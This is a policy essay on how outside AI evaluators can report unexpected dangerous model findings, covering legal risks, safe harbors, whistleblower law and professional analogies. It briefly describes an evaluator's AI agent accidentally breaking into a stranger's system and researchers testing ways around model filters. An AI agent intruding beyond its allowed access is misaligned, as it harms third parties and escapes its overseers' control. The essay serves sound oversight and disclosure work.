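Even naming the broad field of a dangerous capability may tell attackers where to look, which is a particular risk if the model is already public and its safeguards are weak. In that case, the evaluator could wait to name the field until the developer has restricted the model. ISED advises evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the published facts, as well as the facts themselves.

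Evaluators also need to report numbers more carefully for accidental findings than for planned ones, because they have often seen the behavior only a few times. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) of 74% to 89%. If a model gives dangerous advice in three of three attempts, the interval is much wider, from about 29% to 100%. A notice should therefore report that the model gave such advice in "three of three attempts", not that it "always" does.

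Governments have agreed on less than the Canadian advice might suggest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in 2026, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends keeping test questions private so that models aren't trained on them, but says little about withholding dangerous results. It covers only automated tests of models, and excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so most of the incidents of 2026 would fall outside it. The network plans to address agents next.

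The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, along with the model version and every relevant setting. This advice is also useful for unexpected findings, because an evaluator with these records can publish a short notice right away and show the evidence to a qualified checker later.

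### When readers cannot check the evidence

An evaluator that withholds its evidence is asking readers to trust it. It may be wrong, particularly about a field it doesn't specialize in. It may also exaggerate, because alarming results attract attention and funding. A developer can have a similar motive to exaggerate, since calling a model too dangerous to describe also advertises how powerful it is. If the claim is false, outside researchers can't find the mistake, and governments may base policy on it.

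This is a good reason to distrust an announcement that rests on one organization's word, but a weaker one if somebody else has seen the full evidence. Before publishing, the evaluator could give everything to a government institute or a second evaluator with the right expertise, and ask it to repeat the test with its own questions. The public notice would name the second group and report its conclusion, including any disagreement. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but two groups of specialists would have had a chance to catch a false alarm.

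The second group may not be fully independent. Few organizations have the expertise and access to test an unreleased model, and most that do depend on the goodwill of the same developers. An institute in another country, or a university laboratory that does no paid work for AI companies, would be a better choice if the developer agreed to give it access.

The evaluator can also make its claim easier to check without revealing anything dangerous. ISED suggests describing how the experts wrote and validated the secret test questions, and perhaps publishing harmless artificial examples. The evaluator could add a digital fingerprint of its evidence, a short code computed from the files. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the code, and a different result would show that somebody had changed them. The fingerprint would not prove that the evaluator had interpreted the files correctly.

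Developers can also use safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. For each detail the developer wants removed as too dangerous, the evaluator should ask how it would help someone cause harm. A prompt that produces instructions for growing a virus clearly would help, but the date the developer learned of the problem or the number of times its safeguards failed would not.

SB 53 requires developers who remove information from their published documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Evaluators could do the same, and look again at what they withheld once the developer has withdrawn or changed the model. Much of it may then be safe to publish. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous will probably never be safe to publish, so the public will have to rely on the specialists who saw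 them.

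## Legal protection for evaluators who report

A developer may sue an evaluator that warns outsiders about a dangerous model, or cut off the evaluator's access. Some laws and company policies offer protection, but they were written mainly for employees who report their own employer or security researchers who report software flaws. An outside evaluator with an unexpected finding often fits neither description.

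### What an evaluator risks

In the US, an evaluator faces five main risks:

- The developer can sue for breach of contract. A court can order the evaluator to pay for the harm its disclosure caused, and to disclose nothing more.
- The developer can bring a trade secret claim. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, which could include what an unreleased model can do. If the disclosure was willful and malicious, a federal court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages.
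- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the authorization they have. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It too allows lawsuits, and prosecution if someone breaks it willfully for profit.
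- The company can close a researcher's account, which it can do without going to court.

Evaluators under contract mainly face the first two, because the developer has given them access to its systems. Independent researchers have usually agreed only to the terms of use, so the other three matter more to them.

It is uncertain how far the CFAA applies to jailbreaks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their authorization when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they may enter. A customer who types a forbidden question into a chatbot therefore has a reasonable defense. The copyright risk may also be smaller than researchers feared. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting generative AI research from section 1201, partly because it thought the real obstacle to that research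 was companies' control of their platforms.

An evaluator whose agent has broken into a stranger's system takes a further risk by telling the victim, because doing so admits the intrusion. The CFAA's main offenses require intentional access, so they are a poor fit for an agent's accidental intrusion, but the victim could still sue for negligence. A developer's promise not to sue wouldn't prevent this, because it binds only the developer.

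### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition of such research. The researcher's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harming anyone, and the researcher must use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

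The policy guides federal prosecutors only. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws, companies can still sue, and the department can change its policy without asking Congress.

The definition also covers only security flaws. A researcher who asks a chatbot about viruses to see how much it will reveal isn't clearly looking for a security flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, wanted the law to explicitly cover tests for bias and harmful outputs. According to Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne has urged the department to extend its policy to good-faith AI research.

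Some evaluators might not meet the requirement to avoid harm. A firm that mistakenly gave a hacking agent open internet access would have trouble showing that it had designed the test to protect the public.

### How a bug bounty safe harbor works

A company can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by promising not to sue. This is called a safe harbor, and GitHub publishes an unusually detailed one for its bug bounty program.

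| Clause | What GitHub promises | Where the promise stops |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action | Not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith breaches of the program's rules | GitHub alone decides whether a breach was accidental or in good faith |
| Authorization | To treat research that follows the rules as authorized under the CFAA and similar laws | Research outside the rules |
| Copyright | To waive DMCA claims for getting around its technical protections | Applications outside the program's scope |
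| Terms of use | To waive site rules that conflict with the research | Anything except research the program permits |
| Affected companies | To withhold the researcher's identity, and to share the substance of a report only with a company that promises in writing not to sue over it | GitHub cannot permit tests of another company's systems |
| Lawsuits by others | To make it known that the researcher followed the rules | GitHub will not defend or compensate the researcher |

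The protection usually covers only work within the stated scope because it depends on authorization. A company can authorize access only to systems it controls, and it has good reason to exclude fragile or sensitive ones.

Suppose a researcher is testing a listed AI product for ways to hijack it, and the model gives unprompted expert advice on growing a virus. The testing already done is still protected, but asking the model more biology questions to confirm the finding could count as new research outside the scope. The easiest precaution is to stop and ask the company before continuing, which GitHub treats as a significant sign of good faith.

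This kind of safe harbor also protects a researcher's testing more than their disclosures to other people. Anthropic asks participants in its bug bounty not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else until it gives written permission. A participant who warned a government office before then would break the policy and might lose its protection. Anthropic does let researchers tell other organizations about similar flaws in those organizations' services.

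### What seven AI developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a summary by some of the same researchers. Several companies had safe harbors, but mostly for traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

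Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed.

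They also describe researchers who chose less sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts because they didn't know how a company would react. An unexpected finding is especially likely to stay among close contacts, since the researcher has no plan for publishing it.

This part of the study is weaker than its review of written policies. It relies on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such research, so it leaves out people whom the risks had kept from doing it. The study also withholds details of most suspensions to protect the researchers involved, so nobody else can check whether the companies had good reasons.

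The study proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure rules, and would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not penalize good-faith researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

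### What companies offered by 2026

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research, alongside its existing one for security research. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research, to relax conflicting terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

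Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, which meets one of the main demands in the 2024 study. If the company and a researcher disagree, both should look to established practice. The company also should not withdraw protection retroactively. But adoption is voluntary. HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programs, but a company must opt in to the AI safe harbor, and doing so does not widen the program's scope.

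Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, although Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort, which it judges "in our sole determination". The public record of the terms has no entry for either of HackerOne's safe harbors. Someone may simply have left the field blank, but a researcher could not safely assume that the AI safe harbor applied.

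Anthropic had previously run a separate disclosure program that did carry HackerOne's security safe harbor (Anthropic, 2026). The program's text gave Anthropic the sole power to judge good faith, which HackerOne advises against. A researcher who relied on the safe harbor could not have known whether a court would follow it or Anthropic's conflicting term.

Developers have opened some channels for reporting particular dangers. Anthropic set up a HackerOne program in 2026 for jailbreaks that unlock Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 study, though the study found the wording ambiguous. Participants in OpenAI's bounty for biological dangers must sign a nondisclosure agreement. This requirement may be sensible for such dangerous material, but it exposes independent researchers to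 the same contract risk as hired evaluators.

Researchers can still lose their accounts, since neither the commitments HackerOne announced nor Anthropic's bounty terms include a promise to keep those accounts open.

### Whistleblower protection in the United States

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Most are written to address retaliation by employers. An evaluator's staff usually have more to fear from the developer, which does not employ them.

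California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" or using a contract to stop one from reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI concludes that evaluation providers and contractors have no protection. The definition could be read to include outside evaluators, since it describes their work quite well and does not specify who must employ them, but the same provisions refer to workplaces that the developer maintains and to its power to discipline or dismiss the person. An evaluator would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

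California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. If a METR researcher employed in California told the attorney general that a developer had broken SB 53, METR could not legally punish the researcher for reporting it. But the law would not clearly stop the developer from refusing to work with METR again. According to LawAI, New York's general law is broader than California's because it also protects contractors and covers reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

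The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. No contract could take these rights away. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed it in committee in July 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

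The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. A virologist whom OpenAI paid directly as a consultant would therefore be protected from retaliation by OpenAI. An employee of Irregular would be protected from retaliation by Irregular, but not clearly by OpenAI. METR's staff would also lack clear protection from developers, because METR takes no fee from them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including organizations. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence the evaluator's work through a contract, whether or not it pays.

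Congress and the courts have widened whistleblower laws before. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that protection for people who report shareholder fraud also covers employees of a public company's contractors. The precedent only partly fits evaluators, because the employees in that case were suing the contractor they worked for, while an evaluator's staff need protection from the client.

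Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately, because an employer could claim that almost any response was appropriate. This test would be especially hard for outside evaluators, who often don't know what the developer did after receiving their report.

### Protection in the EU and the UK

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 comes much closer to covering outside evaluators. It protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. The breach may be at another organization they dealt with in their job. The directive bans retaliation such as blacklisting and ending a contract early, and it also protects the organization a whistleblower works for. An evaluation organization that lost a contract because an employee reported the developer could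 therefore have a claim.

The directive also excuses whistleblowers from confidentiality duties if they have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They may go public if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

The main limit of the EU Whistleblower Directive is that it covers only reports of actual or likely breaches of certain EU laws. The EU AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act, but a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. It is also doubtful whether an American evaluator could use the directive against an American developer that refused it access to a model in California.

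UK law covers fewer evaluators but more of the dangers they might find. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, as long as they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. A confirmed finding about viruses could well qualify. Workers can tell their employer, the organization responsible for the danger or an official regulator, but must meet stricter conditions to tell anyone else. An agreement cannot override these rights. The law generally doesn't cover volunteers or the genuinely self-employed, and it mainly protects workers against their own employer. AISI's staff are civil servants and have this protection, but they lose it if the disclosure is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

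### The US exception for trade secrets

One US rule applies regardless of who employs the person. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, an individual is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. An evaluator's employee can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer before deciding whether to report it.

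The immunity does not cover telling the press, the public or the victim of an attack. It protects an "individual", so an organization such as METR may not be able to use it. As worded, it also does not block breach-of-contract claims, although US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported a crime to the authorities.

The requirement of a suspected violation is a serious obstacle for evaluators. Suppose a hired firm confirms that an unreleased model gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus. Building a model with that ability does not break the law, so an employee of the firm who told a government biosecurity office would probably not have immunity. If the developer receives the result in writing and then publishes a report denying that ability, the denial could be a materially false statement under SB 53. The employee could then tell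 California's attorney general in confidence, with immunity from trade secret claims. The employee is therefore safer reporting after the developer has misled the public than before the release, when a warning would do more good.

### How the protections apply to each kind of evaluator

The table assumes that the evaluator is reporting something the law in question covers.

| Protection | Hired firm | Unpaid nonprofit | Government institute | Independent researcher |
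|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty safe harbor | Its own contract usually applies instead | Its own agreement usually applies instead | Its own agreement usually applies instead | Yes, within the program's scope |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Staff, against the firm | Paid staff, against the nonprofit | Unlikely; US federal employees have a separate law | Only against a company that pays them |
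| EU directive | Staff and the firm | Staff, volunteers and the nonprofit | Staff | If the testing is part of their work |
| UK law | Staff, mainly against the firm | Paid staff, mainly against the nonprofit | Staff, unless the disclosure is a crime | No |
| Section 1833(b) | Individual staff | Individual staff and volunteers | Individuals, though officials may face other secrecy laws | Yes, but they seldom hold trade secrets |

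The largest gap in US law is the lack of protection for evaluators against retaliation by a developer that does not employ them. Changing the definition of a whistleblower would only partly close this gap. The federal bill would give a successful whistleblower their job back and double back pay, but an evaluator that a developer has shut out mainly needs access to the next model. Courts would need the power to order that access, at least for the rest of an existing contract.

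Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a report. If the law covered evaluators, a developer that dropped one soon after a warning would have to show that it had another reason. A developer could still wait 90 days, so the period for evaluators should run at least until the next major release.

### Whether broad protection would shelter leaks or reckless testing

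Developers have good reason to worry about broad immunity. Someone with a grievance could leak trade secrets and call it a safety warning. A criminal caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher, and a careless tester could escape responsibility for damage they caused.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor depends on what the researcher did, which a court can examine afterward. Researchers would have to follow rules much like those for security testers, and anything illegal would remain illegal. A university that vouched for a researcher would be accountable for misuse of the access it had arranged.

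Protecting researchers without vetting them first works well for most research, because a court can order a researcher who breaks the rules to compensate the company. It works less well for tests involving biological weapons, because a court cannot take back instructions that a criminal has already obtained. For those tests, developers should vet researchers before protecting them, as long as someone independent can review refusals.

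Section 1833(b) gives immunity to individuals who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Limiting evaluators to such disclosures would make a developer's secrets much less likely to reach its competitors. Congress could extend this immunity to organizations, to contract claims, and to reports of dangerous capabilities that a qualified specialist has confirmed, even if nobody has broken the law. The extended immunity would not cover an employee who posted the results online.

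The law should also protect evaluators who report a problem without excusing how they ran the test. Section 1833(b) already works this way, since it gives no immunity for obtaining information through unlawful access. If an agent damages a stranger's systems because the evaluator contained the test badly, the evaluator should still have to pay for the damage, but the developer should not be able to punish the evaluator for telling the stranger what happened.

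Stronger protection could also lead developers to invite fewer evaluators, just as METR fears that harsh reports would. Introducing the protection would be safer where the law requires independent evaluation, because developers would have to give some evaluator access.

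## What to do when the developer does not act

A developer may read an evaluator's warning, disagree with it and release the model anyway, or it may never reply. The evaluator then has to decide whether to tell someone else against the developer's wishes. Auditors, engineers and psychotherapists have long faced similar decisions, and each profession has its own rule for when its members must disclose a client's secrets.

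### Auditors tell the board, then the regulator

In the US, accounting firms that audit public companies must follow Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies when a firm "detects or otherwise becomes aware of" signs during an audit that the company may have broken the law. The firm need not have been looking for them. It then has to work through these steps:

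1. The firm decides whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the company's accounts.
2. It tells management as soon as practicable, and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. It reports directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not put things right in time, and the firm expects to have to resign or change its audit report as a result.
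4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must send the firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the firm has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it still has to send the report.

The company therefore gets the first chance to report itself, and the auditor cannot escape the duty by quitting. Private parties cannot sue the audit firm over what it tells the SEC in such a report, and the SEC can fine a firm that willfully fails to report. Section 10A does not stop the company from replacing its auditor the following year.

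Auditors seldom reach the last step. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years. The accountants' professional body told GAO, the US government's audit office, that companies usually act once their auditor raises a problem (GAO, *Securities Exchange Act*, 2003). The SEC similarly thinks the rule gives auditors leverage over management.

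Some auditors also stay silent. By May 2003, the SEC had received 29 reports and brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, though it could bring cases only over failures it had discovered. Most of the reports were worth following up, as the SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten.

An AI evaluator could take these steps in the same order. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors of AI companies to give their full, unredacted reports to the board and sometimes to regulators, so that the board doesn't depend on management for bad news. But the evaluator would need a trigger other than an illegal act, because a model's dangerous capability usually isn't one.

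### Engineers report when a client overrules them on safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a review board that applies the society's code of ethics to particular cases. One case, *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, closely resembles an AI evaluator's problem. The seller of a 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure, and they agreed that the report would stay confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes and that he would not repair anything before the sale.

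The engineer was not an electrical or mechanical specialist, but he realized that the faults could injure the tenants. He told the owner so and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report. The board found it unethical that he told nobody else.

The board had to reconcile two of the code's rules. Engineers must keep a client's information confidential, except where the law or the code itself authorizes or requires disclosure. If a client overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Because the code requires this notification, the confidentiality rule allows it. The board added that public safety takes precedence because the code calls it "paramount".

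The apartment case supports a duty to report findings outside the mandate, even those outside the professional's specialty. The owner had admitted the faults, which made the case easier in one respect than most AI cases. An evaluator that sees alarming advice about viruses still has to find out whether the advice is accurate.

NSPE also allows time for a response. In another case, an engineer had told a town official about a danger. The board wanted him to write to the property's new owner as well, and to go to county or state building officials if nobody dealt with the problem within a specific period. In a third NSPE case, an engineer phoned the county building official about a building that might collapse, and the official did not call back. An evaluator should likewise have a second office to try if the first does not respond.

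The code cannot protect an engineer from the consequences of following it. NSPE describes an engineer whose supervisor overruled him about a product's safety and then fired him for taking his concerns to senior management. He contacted a federal agency only after losing his job.

### Therapists protect a person they can identify

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) records the account of Tatiana Tarasoff's parents. By their account, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's Berkeley hospital in August 1969 that he planned to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further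 action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

The court ruled that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else, or who should conclude it by the profession's standards, must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. When protecting the victim requires breaking confidentiality, the therapist should do so discreetly and only as far as the danger requires.

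The therapists had already told the police, but the court did not accept that this was necessarily enough. An evaluator can similarly conclude that telling a developer is not enough if the evaluator can see that the developer has done nothing and that somebody else remains in danger.

Four years later the same court, the Supreme Court of California, limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he murdered one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn of a nonspecific threat to nonspecific victims. California's present statute, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim". *No duty to warn in California* stresses that the duty is to protect people, so a therapist can sometimes meet it without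 warning anyone.

Therapists have better legal protection than engineers. In *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010) counted 37 states with statutes on the duty to protect, all of which shield a therapist who breaks confidentiality in good faith to protect someone. Plaintiffs won only six of the 70 appeals in the study.

Some of these statutes require a warning, while others only permit one. Appeal courts sent seven of 14 cases from the permissive states back for more litigation, compared with ten of 51 from the states that require a warning. The numbers are small, and the difference could be chance. But a professional who can choose whether to warn plausibly has more to defend afterward, and an evaluator who is allowed but not required to report could have the same problem.

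| | Auditor | Engineer | Therapist in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty to tell outsiders | An illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, which the company has not put right | A client overrules the engineer and endangers life or property | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable person |
| Who hears | The board, then the SEC | The client and a suitable authority | The victim, the police or whoever else can help |
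| Deadline | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | A reasonable period, set case by case | No fixed period |
| Who protects the professional | Federal law bars private lawsuits over the report | Nobody, under the code itself | State law gives immunity for carrying out the duty |

The therapist's rule works when an AI agent has broken into a particular company, because the evaluator knows whom to protect. It is little help with a dangerous capability, which threatens people nobody can identify. The engineer's rule is the best starting point for those findings because it applies even without a known victim or a broken law, and under it the evaluator tells an authority instead of the public.

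### The case for a duty to tell outsiders

The people a dangerous model might hurt did not agree to the test, and they can't protect themselves from a danger they have never heard of. If only the evaluator knows about it and says nothing, those people remain exposed.

Strangers usually bear much of the risk, but the evaluator is less often the only one who knows about it. Once the evaluator has reported a finding, the developer knows too and can often study it better. A government institute may also be testing the same model. But the evaluator may be the only party that knows of the danger and has no product to launch, which matters most when the developer has rejected the finding without checking it.

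Knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty. The Supreme Court of California explained that US law traditionally requires people to warn of someone else's conduct only if they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The court found that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient, and thought it could support a duty to third parties. An evaluator has a comparable relationship with the developer that let it examine the model in private. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist can sometimes have a patient confined, while an evaluator cannot stop a launch.

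The argument also assumes that telling someone would help. Telling a government office might save lives if the office can test the model or press for a delay. If it has neither the staff nor the power to act, telling it would only increase the number of people who know.

### The case against

Most alarms about rare dangers are false, as the earlier examples from medicine and test records showed. The court in *Thompson* quoted a calculation in which a test that is 95% accurate flags 95 future killers and 4,995 harmless people. If an evaluator reported every suspicious transcript to the government, about as large a share of its reports would be false alarms.

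But the calculation assumes that nobody checks the alarms before acting on them. An evaluator can have a specialist confirm a finding first. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. The *Tarasoff* court accepted some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives, partly because a warning does much less harm than locking someone up. Similarly, a confidential inquiry that clears a model within a few days does much less harm than a public accusation.

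Disclosure can lead to leaks, because every extra person who sees a dangerous transcript could lose, sell or misuse it. This is a good argument against sending out transcripts, but a poor one against selective disclosure to an office that keeps reports confidential, as the SEC does with Section 10A reports.

Developers could respond to disclosures by inviting fewer evaluators or showing them less, a concern METR shares. Justice William Clark predicted a similar effect in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, which required therapists to take reasonable care to protect people their patients threatened. He thought the ruling would increase violence because potentially violent people would avoid therapy or hide their thoughts from therapists, and some would go untreated and hurt someone.

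Some evidence supports Clark's view. Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%. If that is right, the laws led to more deaths than they prevented. The estimate depends on which states count as having a mandatory duty, which researchers disagree about. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014) report in *The Tarasoff Rule* that an earlier review by Edwards counted 33 such states, while another review counted 27. The psychiatrist Alan Stone warned in 1976 that the duty could be disastrous for psychotherapy, but acknowledged in 1984 that it had done less damage than he feared. He was judging its effect on the practice of therapy, so his change of mind does not refute a finding about homicides.

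Developers may be easier to deter than patients, because there are only a few leading ones and all of them would hear about a disclosure. Auditors avoid this problem because the law requires public companies to have audits, so a company that dislikes one auditor's report still has to let another one in. Where AI evaluation is voluntary, a developer can stop inviting outsiders, so both a duty to report and stronger legal protection would be safer where evaluation is compulsory.

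The argument that evaluators should stay silent to keep their access also assumes that this access protects people. It does if the developer fixes most of what evaluators find. But an evaluator that stays silent about one ignored danger to keep its access will have the same reason to stay silent about the next. The public most needs an evaluator when a developer refuses to act, and in that situation the evaluator's access does little to protect them.

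Telling the developer before reporting a finding elsewhere may reduce the damage to the relationship. In research that Johnson and colleagues describe, therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that the warning improved their relationship or did not affect it, while warnings they had not discussed harmed it. These are the therapists' own impressions, and the patients they felt able to talk to may have been easier to work with. Still, an evaluator has little to lose by telling the developer what it is about to report and to whom.

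### Weighing the harms

An evaluator can compare these considerations roughly. Telling an outsider does more good than harm if:

p × A > (1 − p) × F + L

Here p is the chance that the finding is real, A is the harm that disclosure would prevent if it is, F is the harm from a false alarm, and L is the harm from losing access to later models. When estimating A, evaluators should leave out any harm the developer would have prevented anyway and subtract the harm from any misuse the disclosure would encourage.

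The numbers below are invented. Suppose if the finding is real, releasing the model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 100 deaths on average. A confidential report to a government office would prevent a fifth of that harm, so A is 20 deaths. A false alarm would delay a useful model, causing harm equivalent to two deaths. If the evaluator lost access, it would miss other dangers, causing harm equivalent to five deaths.

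| Situation | p | A | F | L | Harm averted (p × A) | Harm caused ((1 − p) × F + L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report after a specialist supports the finding | 60% | 20 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 5.8 | Report |
| Private report before anyone checks | 20% | 20 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.6 | Check first |
| The government office can do little | 60% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | Don't report |
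| A false alarm does five times the harm | 60% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 9 | Report |
| Lost access does three times the harm | 60% | 20 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 15.8 | Don't report |
| Public announcement of the danger | 60% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 19 | Don't announce |

In the last row, publicity would prevent more harm than a private report (30 instead of 20), but it would also attract misuse that causes 25 in harm, for a net reduction of 5. Under these assumptions, even certainty that the danger is real would not justify an announcement.

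False alarms matter less than the debate about them suggests. With the other numbers from the first row, a private report is worthwhile as long as the harm from a false alarm is below 17.5. The result depends much more on A. If the average death toll were 10 instead of 100, A would fall to 2 and the evaluator should not report. If it were 1,000, A would be 200, and reporting would be right even if lost access did three times the harm. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack to within a factor of ten, so the formula cannot settle close cases.

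The evaluator can work on p, A and L. Asking a specialist can raise or lower p within a day or two. Choosing an office that can act raises A, and a contract that protects access after a report lowers L.

An evaluator should have a duty, not just permission, to report privately if a qualified specialist has confirmed that many lives are at risk, the developer's leadership has had a fair chance to respond, and some authority could reduce the danger. For less serious or less certain findings, permission is enough.

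### A worked example, ten days before release

A firm is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Ten days before the launch, one of its staff reads a transcript in which the model gives apparently credible help with a biological weapon. The firm's agreement forbids it to tell anyone except the developer.

The tester stops asking the model about the subject, because the answers could themselves be dangerous, and tells the head of the firm. The firm restricts access to the transcript and notifies the developer that afternoon, stating that no biologist has checked the result. These steps do not break the agreement.

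The next day, the firm looks for a second opinion. It can't show the transcript to an outside biologist without permission, so it proposes one who will sign the same confidentiality terms, and the developer agrees. If the developer had refused, the firm could have asked for a written assessment by the developer's own biologist, which would be less useful but still worth having. The firm also calls a lawyer, who can start with the contract without seeing the transcript.

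With eight days left, the biologist estimates a 60% chance that the advice would help an untrained person. The firm had privately guessed 20%. Based on the numbers in the table, going to the government is now worth considering if the developer does nothing, though it would have been a mistake the day before.

The developer's project manager replies a day later that biology is outside the firm's mandate and that the public version's filters will block such requests. The manager could well be right about the filters, so the firm asks to try the same requests on the public version, along with some attempts to get around the filters. If the filters held up, the danger would be much smaller and the firm should probably go no further. The manager says there is no time for a test.

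Six days before launch, the firm writes to the developer's board. The one-page letter describes what the model did, what the biologist concluded, and the manager's refusal to allow a retest, and it asks for a decision within three days. An auditor's client gets only one business day because its board just has to send a notice, but this board needs time to have the model tested. The letter still does not break the agreement, and it reaches people who can overrule the manager.

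The three days pass without an answer. The firm asks for permission to inform one government office in confidence, and the developer refuses. The lawyer advises that no law requires the firm to report, that legal immunity probably does not apply, and that the developer could sue.

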